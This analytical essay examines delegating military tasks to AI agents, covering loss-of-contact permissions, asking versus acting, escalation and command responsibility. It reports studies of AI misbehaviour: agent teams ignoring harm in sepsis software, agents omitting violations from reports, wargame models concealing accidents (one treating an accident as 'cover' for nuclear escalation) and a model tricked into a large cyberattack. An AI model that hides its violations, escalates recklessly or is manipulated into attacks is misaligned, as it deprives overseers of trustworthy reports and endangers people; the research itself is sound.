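A weapon that loses contact can still keep some of its permissions. Burak Oktenli, a researcher on autonomous systems, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might lose permission to fire but still be allowed to navigate, track a target and relay data. The rules for the drones at the river might look like this.

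| Action | In contact | Out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, watch and track guns | Yes | Yes |
| Transmit a report | Yes | Every ten minutes, because transmitting can reveal the drone's position |
| Fire on a gun that a person has selected | Yes | For ten minutes after the last contact, if the gun has not moved |
| Fire on a newly found gun | With approval | No |
| Fly over the town | With approval | No |

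The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had an explicit rule like the one for newly found guns. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it could not engage a target unless an authorised person had selected it. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence and has a more general rule. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so limits for a reconnaissance drone or a casualty robot must come from elsewhere. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, but no new text appears to be public.

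An expiry time can stop a drone without a radio message. If the drones' authority to fire ends at 0300, a drone that does not receive the news about the garrison will still stop then, after 80 minutes of pointless attacks. If the authority lasts only 30 minutes unless renewed, and the commander last renewed it at 0130, it ends at 0200. However, an enemy who jams the radio for half an hour can then disarm the drones when the brigade needs them. Authority can also end with an event the drone can observe, such as the last vehicle leaving the ford.

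Actions that cannot be undone deserve separate treatment. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing over a decision in time is more valuable when early errors are irreversible. Killing someone and destroying the only bridge are irreversible, and some movements are too. A drone can fly back from the ford, but if the enemy has seen it there, the commander can't recover the surprise.

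Some agents need a default other than "stop". A ground robot can stand still, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying somewhere and a boat drifts. The reconnaissance drone in Corbett's Modern War Institute article flies back to report, which also lets its operator send it out again with a revised intent.

The commander also has to decide how an agent regains a permission it has lost. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A link that returns for two seconds shouldn't be enough to let the drone fire again, because an enemy could then influence when the weapon may act by switching a jammer on and off. The casualty robot's limits, by contrast, loosened when it lost contact. That may be reasonable for an unarmed vehicle whose passenger will die if it waits, but it would be a dangerous default for the drones.

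### The case for continuing and the case for halting

Many weapons are meant to work without a radio link. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a main attraction of lethal autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent. Just Security reports that in the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

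An essay in War on the Rocks defends letting an agent continue because the human judgment that matters comes before deployment, when a person authorises the use of force. Conventional weapons don't have continuous human oversight either. This argument is convincing for a missile that flies for three minutes towards a fixed target, but less so for a drone that searches for three hours, since much more can change after the authorisation.

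Halting can also kill people. If an air-defence system holds its fire whenever someone jams it, missiles get through. The 2023 directive acknowledges this problem by distinguishing never engaging from its own aim, which is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. If weapons always stopped when they lost contact, an enemy could also protect any place by jamming around it.

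Oktenli replies that the enemy will be jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full permission to fire does not restore the information it has lost. A weapon with reduced permissions can still watch and track. This is a good answer where a delay is tolerable, but a drone that only watches the guns will not stop them shelling the crossing. A commander who must silence them even if the radio is jammed needs another means, such as artillery aimed at positions that people have already checked.

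Halting makes most sense when no human has selected the target, the action is irreversible and the information is old. It makes most sense to continue when waiting would hurt someone and the agent can reverse its actions. Defensive fire is difficult because both waiting and firing may kill people. It helps to authorise a narrow category of targets in advance, such as incoming missiles and drones within a set distance of the troops, and to exclude crewed aircraft.

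### When to ask and when to act

While the link works, an agent that is unsure of an order can ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats this as a value-of-information problem, in which the agent decides whether less uncertainty is worth an interruption or a delay. In its simplest form, the agent should ask if

chance of misreading × harm if it has misread > cost of delay.

Suppose a misreading would do 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the commander uses, and the delay from asking would do 3. If the chance of misreading is 5%, the expected harm of acting without asking is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 3, so the agent should ask. At 2% the expected harm is 2, so it should act. At 3% the two choices are equally good.

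The rule depends on a probability that the agent may supply. If the agent reports 2% when the true probability is 5%, it calculates an expected harm of 2 instead of 5, and acts. Over 100 such decisions, acting would do a total harm of about 500, compared with 300 for asking every time. An officer who checked the agent's log would find that the agent had applied the rule correctly each time, but to the wrong probability.

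Testers can look for this error by giving the agent orders with known meanings and counting its mistakes on those where it reported a 2% risk. They need many such orders, because with only 100, an agent whose true rate was 5% would still have about a 12% chance of making two mistakes or fewer. Until there is better evidence, a commander can lower the threshold for asking. If the true risk might be two and a half times what the agent reports, the agent should ask whenever it reports more than 1.2%.

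The commander, not the agent, should set the figure for harm. If the harm is set at 1,000 instead of 100, the agent should act alone only when the chance of misreading is below 0.3%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 1,000 test runs without a failure. For actions that serious, requiring approval every time is simpler.

The calculation also assumes that someone replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) criticises an earlier model for ignoring the possibility that no timely reply arrives. If there is only a 50% chance of a reply and the agent goes ahead without one, asking prevents an expected harm of only 2.5, which is less than the harm of 3 caused by the delay. An agent with a 5% chance of misreading should then no longer ask. An enemy could therefore make it rational for the agent to act without asking by blocking half the messages. For irreversible actions,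 the remedy is to make the agent hold when it gets no reply.

One person may also have many agents to answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one human, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. Each agent can search existing records, ask, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. They show that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone is always best, because every question delays the others. An agent with other work can also benefit from asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, their method reduced total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

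In the model, agents never act on a guess and the human's answers are always right, so it deals with saving time and can't show when a misreading is dangerous. Its advice about timing still seems useful. A drone that doesn't know whether the mill beside the ford is off limits should ask at launch, not when it is above the mill. It should ask the commander whether protecting the mill matters more than destroying a gun beside it, but its camera is a better source on whether anybody is inside.

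### The authority gap

Asking is useless if the agent acts before anyone can reply. In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli calls this problem the authority gap, the difference between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Suppose a drone announces an attack and fires four seconds later unless an officer objects. If the officer needs 20 seconds to understand the message, the drone fires before the officer can object, and the commander is answerable for an attack that no person decided on.

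Oktenli's main example is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. A model did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations, and people took part at only a few decision points. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised exercise, so Oktenli wants the final permission check to happen outside the model. He also warns that steps that each look harmless can do harm together. An officer who approves moving a drone, then scanning a building, then tracking a car may not notice that these steps amount to preparing a strike.

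His remedy is to treat silence as refusal rather than consent. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a set time and aborts if authorisation doesn't arrive. How much it may do alone depends on what is at stake. It could reposition itself freely, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's approval.

This closes the gap for actions that can wait. It doesn't work against a missile that will hit in ten seconds, and Oktenli accepts that short-range defences need different rules. It also doesn't give officers more time to review each request, so they may authorise actions without much judgment.

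### Building the limits in beforehand

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that approval at the last step comes too late, because by then the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human a narrow choice. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

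Synthesized command and control is a proposal to build the commander's intent and limits into the software before the operation. Engineers would turn the purpose, the acceptable risk and the rules of engagement into constraints and weights that influence every decision the system makes. Guidance that changes slowly, such as the purpose, would have a steady influence, while the weight given to the system's quick reactions to events would vary with conditions. The less people could intervene, the more detailed the built-in guidance would have to be.

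So far this is a sketch, because Annett and Giordano don't explain how to turn "the people of the town are safe in their homes" into a weight, and they give no test results. They have also changed their emphasis. An earlier version, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), called for immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designated or engaged a target. They accepted some delay because it would allow better judgment.

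The main objection is that limits written early can be wrong later. Suppose the staff ban all attacks on the town at 2200 because families are at home there. By 0200 the families have fled to the mill beside the ford. The software now protects empty houses and may treat the mill as an ordinary building. The design also looks weakest when the purpose changes, because the purpose is what it keeps most fixed. When the garrison breaks out, a system with a strong built-in aim of clearing the ford will keep trying to clear it until someone can contact the system and change the aim.

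*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) makes a related proposal, an "advance control directive" modelled on the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders and experts would authorise a system's future actions while they still had time to think. They would prepare by watching simulations that slow down very fast decisions and speed up very slow ones. This should produce better limits, but the staff at 2200 still can't know where the families will be four hours later. Unlike a patient who is still able to decide, a commander without a radio link also can't revoke the directive.

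One partial remedy is to write down the assumption behind each limit. The ban on attacking the town assumes that the families are there. If a drone sees a crowd at the mill, the assumption has probably failed, and the drone should hold its fire and report. This works only for assumptions that somebody has listed and the drone's sensors can check.

### Who calls a halt in a team of agents

When eight drones work together, each may see that something is wrong and leave it to the others. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

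In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient, but no design could do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

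Results on one task did not predict results on another. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A commander therefore can't infer that a new team will behave well because single agents, or a team on a different job, have a good record.

The main cause on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents. When they found that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or pass it on. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

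Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work. On the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, nor did making agents refer concerns to the manager. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole team and named one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work.

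Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models on civilian tasks, and no team had to obey a halt or work through jamming. Even so, the experiment suggests that, as a precaution, the order to the eight drones could name one as lead, with authority to make the others hold their fire, and another as deputy in case the lead is lost. The lead should be able to withdraw permissions but not grant them, because if it runs the same model as the others, it may share their misreading. If news of the garrison reached only the lead at 0140, the lead could then stop all eight drones, as long as they were still in contact with one another.

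## How a misread order can lead to escalation

Halting a team of drones doesn't undo what one of them has already done. If a drone has fired on the wrong side of a border, people in another country have to decide what the attack meant without having seen the order. This can lead to inadvertent escalation, which is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that follows from acts not meant to cause it. A misread order can cause such a rise even if both governments want to avoid a war.

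### From one aircraft to an air base

Davidovic gives the sample order "maintain air superiority over sector 7". Suppose the sector lies along the border with a hostile neighbour, and the two countries are not at war.

1. The commander wants friendly aircraft to be able to work on the home side of the border. The agent takes the order to mean that it should meet unknown aircraft as early as possible. It sends an armed drone across the border, and the drone shoots down a surveillance plane with four people on board.
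2. The neighbour's officers have a radar track, a wreck and four dead. They don't have the order or the agent's log, so they can't tell a misreading from a plan.
3. Their intelligence staff point out that the home side moved fighters forward this week, and that shooting down a surveillance plane would be a sensible way to open an attack. The neighbour fires missiles at the drone's base and regards this as a limited reply.
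4. At the home side's headquarters, the agent's last report reads "hostile track intercepted, sector secure". Nobody there knows that the drone crossed the border, so the missiles look like an unprovoked attack.
5. The home side strikes the missile launchers. Both governments now have real attacks to point to, and it hardly matters how the first one happened.

*AI and International Security*, Puscas's 2023 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the general form of this path, in which a system that isn't robust malfunctions, leading to miscalculation and escalation between states.

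The home side could still break the chain at step 4 by explaining the mistake, but only if it knows about it. In the office tests by Lee and colleagues, agents often left their violations out of their final reports. A headquarters that relies on the agent's account may therefore learn about the border crossing from its enemy. A separate record of where each drone flew would be a better source.

Escalation isn't inevitable. About two weeks after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

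### Less time to explain

Suppose the home side needs 10 minutes to notice that the drone crossed the border, 20 to find the order and the log, and 30 to agree on a message and get it to the neighbour. If the neighbour's commanders take two hours to respond to the attack, the explanation arrives an hour before they act. If software offers them targets at once and they fire after 15 minutes, the explanation arrives 45 minutes after they fire.

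An automated response leaves no time for people to intervene. An essay in Just Security's symposium on AI governance warns that states could threaten automatic armed responses when someone crosses a threshold, such as the edge of their airspace. Such a threat might deter a government from sending a drone across, but it can't deter a crossing that no government chose.

Haste could also affect decisions about nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out the argument that states may fear losing a fast conventional war before their leaders can make a reasoned decision. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands, or authorise lower commanders in advance to use them. Speed also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgments.

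According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. The commentary also cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. Most border incidents leave more time than a missile attack, but a government can't undo a response it has already carried out.

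### How an opponent judges an accident

The neighbour's staff have to estimate how likely it is that the home side meant to shoot down the plane. In an invented example, they thought before the incident that there was a 20% chance the home side was planning an attack. If it was, there was a 50% chance that it would begin with a strike like this one. If it wasn't, there was a 5% chance of such a strike by accident.

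Imagine 100 crises like this. In 20 of them the home side is planning an attack, and 10 of those begin with this kind of strike. In the other 80 it is not, and an accident produces the same strike in 4. That makes 14 strikes, of which 10 are deliberate:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%.

Now suppose everyone knows that the home side's drones are unreliable, with a 20% chance of an accident. Accidents then produce 16 strikes instead of 4, and the probability that this strike was deliberate falls to 10 in 26, or about 38%. An accident is therefore easier to believe in when the drones are known to be unreliable.

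The possibility of a misread order can also make it easier to disguise a deliberate attack as a mistake. A government that wants to destroy its neighbour's surveillance plane can expect the neighbour to hesitate before responding, which makes the attack more attractive. If the neighbour's staff realise this, they should raise their estimate of how likely a deliberate attack was to begin with.

| Chance that an attack was planned | Chance of an accidental strike | Probability that the strike was deliberate |
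|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 20% | 38% |
| 40% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% |

In the last row, the home side's drones are still unreliable, but this no longer makes the excuse more credible.

The number of strikes can also mislead the staff. Two simultaneous strikes are stronger evidence of a deliberate attack than one if they come from two pilots who make mistakes independently. If each pilot had a 5% chance of an accidental strike, both would strike by accident only 0.25% of the time, and the probability of a deliberate attack would rise from 71% to 98%. But two drones that run the same model may misread the same order in the same way. If they always did, a double accident would be as likely as a single one, and the probability would stay at 71%.

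An apology should change the estimate only a little, since a deliberate attacker could also apologize. Suppose the home side would claim an accident after 90% of real accidents and 60% of planned attacks. The claim then lowers the probability of a planned attack from 71% to about 63%. Grounding all the drones and pulling back the fighters would be more convincing, because an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise. If the home side would do this after 90% of accidents but only 10% of planned attacks, the probability falls from 71% to about 22%.

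No one has measured such figures for a real system, and staff in a crisis would have to guess them all. The neighbour might strike back even at a 38% chance of a deliberate attack if it fears losing its own aircraft on the ground.

### Less forgiveness for machines

A government might retaliate for a strike even if it believes the strike was an accident. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with US national security experts. The experts judged an accident that killed American troops to be more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

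Just Security suggests that a state hit by a strike might retaliate to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". On this view, the offence is the rival's deliberate decision to rely on the machine, even if the strike itself was unintended. Telling the state that "the drone did it" could then make matters worse.

However, the same study also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The neighbour's officials might therefore be slower to act if their own software warned that an attack was under way.

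These answers came from experts in one country, who were responding to imagined crises before ChatGPT made AI familiar. They don't show what a foreign government would do after losing four people, but they are a reason not to assume that learning a machine was at fault will calm an opponent.

### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Language models have faced similar choices in games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most detailed recent study, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

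On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw them described in words, without numbers to show which were more severe.

Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. The table gives the share in which it reached each level.

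| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate actual use, because it includes every option ranked above a tactical strike, and two of those options are only threats. Even so, the models treated small nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool and mostly stopped short of destroying cities. By contrast, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

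Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from signals to strikes.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which started with a symbolic gesture of restraint, at any point in the tournament. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible explanation is that the game's rules usually made conceding a losing move. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won.

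Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games compared with six of six without one, although it escalated about as far in both kinds of game.

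The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the escalation. In one, both leaders were told that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. The result still matters for anyone who tests military agents, because orders usually contain a deadline. A test without one may make the model look more cautious than it will be under a commander's orders.

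### Accidents that the opponent could not recognise

The game also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear signal or anything more severe, the software had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing that choice with one up to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The software told the model about the accident but did not tell its opponent.

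Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because the rule moved its chosen action up to a higher step. In one game it chose a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule moved this up three steps to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Gemini, the opponent in both games, was shown only the resulting attack. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war.

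Those two games ended on the same turn as their accidents, so they show how far an outcome can go beyond what a leader chose but not how an opponent would reply. The other accidents are more useful for studying replies. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompt invited models to consider signalling that an escalation had been unintended, but none told its opponent. One reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for the deliberate nuclear move it was about to make.

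Opponents tended to treat accidents as intentional. After an accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote of its rival's "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's acts by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Payne gives examples but no count, so it is unclear how often opponents made this mistake.

Claude's opponents also had some reason to assume the worst. At the middle and upper levels of escalation, Claude went beyond what it had announced 60–70% of the time, so an accident that took it further than its announcement looked just like its normal play. A government that often bluffs would also struggle to persuade a rival that one of its drones had misread an order.

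### What earlier games found

Concern about escalation by language models grew after *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) described a game in which the same model ran eight invented countries. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and lasted 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then summarised the consequences.

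All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some form of escalation, which was often sudden and hard to predict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that details of the prompts probably affected the results. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human feedback, escalated the most.

The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. In Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and their responses changed with the scenario. According to Payne, the models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. The comparison with people is valuable because neither Rivera's game nor Payne's had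 human players.

Payne's tournament suggests that models newer than those of 2024 still have the problem. It also added two features that matter for misread orders: players declared what they intended separately from the action they chose, and an accident could make that action more severe. But newer work makes it harder to say that AI has a uniform tendency to escalate. GPT-5.2 was restrained or aggressive depending on the scenario, and single-question tests about real countries found large differences between models and between the states they advised. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording the prompt for a military crisis, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

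### From games to real crises

The most common objection to these games is that no government will put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the decision to use them, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control them. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's armed forces found no project on nuclear decisions.

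This is a good argument against reading Payne's results as a forecast of nuclear war. Payne also writes that nobody proposes letting models make these decisions. But the argument doesn't apply to the border example, where people lead both countries and a model controls only one drone. It also doesn't apply to leaders who take advice from software, although AI Frontiers doubts that they would follow it against their own judgment.

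The games also leave out human checks that have worked in the past. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Payne's game had no duty officer to question a report and no ally to urge patience. However, Horowitz notes that a future officer in Petrov's position who trusted an AI system too much might be less likely to suspect an error.

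The countries in these games are invented, so they have no trade to lose or voters to answer to unless the prompt mentions some. This could make models more reckless than they would be when advising a real government. Other features of the games may make the danger look smaller than it is. Payne's players received tidy summaries of the military balance and could finish their reasoning before the next turn began. Officers in a real crisis may have to decide within ten minutes, using contradictory reports.

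For these reasons, the percentages can't be used to estimate what would happen in a war. The games are more useful as evidence that certain failures are possible, and some of those failures have practical remedies. For example, the models did not report their accidents. An armed force could require its agents to report immediately any act that goes beyond their orders, and then stage accidents in a simulator to see whether they do.

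### How AI could make escalation less likely

AI might also help people stop a crisis. Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that it will make nuclear war more likely. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Algorithms might prevent some of the mistakes people make when they are tired, angry or badly trained. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over how a conflict develops, so both have reasons to avoid automating the most dangerous decisions.

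In the border example, software could help the neighbour judge the strike. It could check within seconds whether the home side's tankers, submarines and other drones were moving as they would before an attack. If nothing else had moved, a deliberate attack would be less likely. But the software might misclassify the home side's preparations for defence as preparations to attack.

Horowitz acknowledges that almost no evidence from actual use supports either side, and suggests that both could be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and may trust it too little later, when it has improved. How much risk a nuclear state takes with AI should also depend on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to automate its response.

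Schneider similarly expects that AI could reduce errors caused by fear, anger and fatigue, but worries about overconfidence. In her wargames about cyber weapons, players on the brink of nuclear conflict received a tool for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that its effects were uncertain, but they routinely overestimated it, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. A commander could make the same mistake with an AI system.

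There is some experimental evidence that instructions can restrain a model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's game using a small model, Mistral-7B, in a scenario that started without a conflict. They ran each version ten times and scored every country's actions, giving higher scores to more severe ones.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
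|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its answers much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified game produced about six nuclear actions in ten runs, and there were none with the request to think about de-escalation. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the score by 8%. A headquarters that wants restraint should probably ask for it directly rather than expect the model to infer it from background reading.

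Making a model's answers less random is a less dependable remedy because the model then picks its most likely choice more often. If that choice is aggressive, the model could become more consistently aggressive.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but they come from one small model in one scenario, and the test did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. This matters because restraint can lead to defeat. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and its opponents exploited this to beat it every time. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, a sentence or two in the model's instructions more than halved escalation, so a careless sentence about winning quickly might increase it.

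Agreements between governments could help after a misreading. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that American and Soviet officials used to manage incidents between their navies. It would give states a forum to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Just Security likewise argues that less human involvement in military operations will probably require more human involvement in diplomacy. In the border example, the two countries could agree to announce armed drone patrols near the border and to keep a line open between their air-defence headquarters. The neighbour could then ask about the drone before firing at its base, and the officer who answered would need to know where the drone had been.

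## Deciding what to delegate and who is responsible

If a drone misreads an order, crosses a border and shoots down a surveillance plane, the neighbouring government will want to know who is responsible. The commander didn't order the crossing, the duty officer didn't know about it, and the drone can't be put on trial. An armed force can settle much of this beforehand by deciding which tasks to give to agents and who will answer for them. Nichols, Hepworth and colleagues, and Davidovic each propose a way to decide. They differ most on whether a commander can be responsible for a result without understanding how the agent reached it.

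### Commanding agents as subordinates

Nichols argues that AI agents should be commanded like forces rather than used like tools. An agent that chooses its own steps while out of contact is doing a subordinate's job. The commander should therefore learn what the agent can do, tell it the intent, set its limits and watch how it performs when cut off.

This view is attractive mainly because it gives every agent a named human owner. An army can relieve or punish a soldier who fails, but an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander is therefore responsible even for tasks that agents give one another and that no human wrote. Nichols wants to prevent anyone from avoiding responsibility by blaming an agent.

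He proposes starting with half a dozen officers, each commanding a unit of agents for a year with a staff of ten, including the commander. The staff would include a technical officer to certify the agents and a lawyer to set boundaries before each mission. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical attack. They would record which model they used, what they ordered, what tasks the agents issued and when people intervened.

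Calling an AI agent a subordinate may lead people to trust it as they would a human one. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might think it had grown attached to the sergeant, as a dog would, when in fact a software quirk makes it favor familiar signals. An essay from the National Defense University's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* argues against letting agents drive military command at all. Human commanders can slow the pace of a fight, but systems built for speed may keep reacting to each other until nobody can follow the escalation.

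Nichols proposes replacing personal trust with qualification on real missions, and setting abort criteria and escalation thresholds in advance. This is convincing for slow work but less so for cyber operations, where he wants to start. An agent there could disrupt another country's systems before its commander had read the first report. He acknowledges that his own experience, with agents that search for cheap computer hardware, may not carry over to war.

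### Command in place of control

Many people in the debate on autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues take this to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. The operator therefore needs good information, time to understand it and a way to stop the system. Such control usually depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for the operator gives up much of the machine's speed.

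Hepworth and colleagues would replace it with "meaningful human command", which applies mission command to machines. The machines would choose their own actions within bounds that the armed force has tested and certified. A commander would still be responsible for them, as a colonel is responsible for a regiment without steering every platoon. They also reject the idea that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap", because people always make a chain of decisions before such a weapon is fielded.

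However, a chain of decisions can divide the blame until no one's share is large enough to matter. Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to rest on the controls and norms of the whole unit. The National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* warns that passive oversight and diffuse responsibility create the most dangerous conditions. Suppose the soldier in the casualty robot had died during the detour it began without approval. The commander could have pointed to the limit in the order, the engineers to the rule that loosened it, and the certifying officials to the tests the vehicle had passed.

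Hepworth and colleagues would reply that the commander keeps authority over the mission and its outcome, and that people can inspect the vehicle's decisions afterwards. This arrangement works better if somebody has accepted each risk in writing beforehand. The official who certified the loosening rule would then be responsible for the rule, and the commander would be responsible for sending the vehicle under it, as long as someone had told the commander about it.

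Their proposal also relies on a shared understanding between commander and machine. They concede that researchers have measured only the human side of this understanding and have not even defined the machine's side. For now, the proposal's safety depends mostly on the bounds and the tests.

### Keeping some agents out of lethal work

Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgment must form part of an ordinary explanation of what happened. If someone asks why a missile hit one building and not another, the answer should include a person's reasons. When a language-model agent decides which sensors to believe, which reports to combine and what to show the commander, the agent's choices make up most of the explanation. Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justify using such agents for data fusion (combining information from many sources) or battle management in lethal operations,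 now or in the foreseeable future.

Davidovic argues that even when a person approves a strike, the selection of evidence shown to that person can explain the decision. In her example, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. He leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor makes the formal decision to charge the suspect, who is innocent, because of the evidence the officer selected.

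Yet the officer in the story is human, and commanders have always relied on analysts who leave things out. Few people would dismiss a general's judgment because a captain chose which reports the general read. Davidovic could respond that the captain's judgment is also human, and that the captain can be asked to defend it. That part of the explanation no longer applies if an agent replaces the captain.

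She considers two other places where people might exercise judgment. One is in design and testing, but by the time of a strike the agent has formed its own sub-goals and memory, so the designers' intentions explain little of what it does. The other is live supervision, but she thinks the agent would handle too much data for people to follow. They would need a second AI system to watch it, and that system would have to interpret too.

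Her argument is strongest when officers see only the agent's summary. It is weaker if an analyst compares each proposed target with a new photograph, because the analyst can then give a human reason for the strike, such as "the photograph shows a gun", but the analyst still can't learn from the photograph what the agent didn't pass on.

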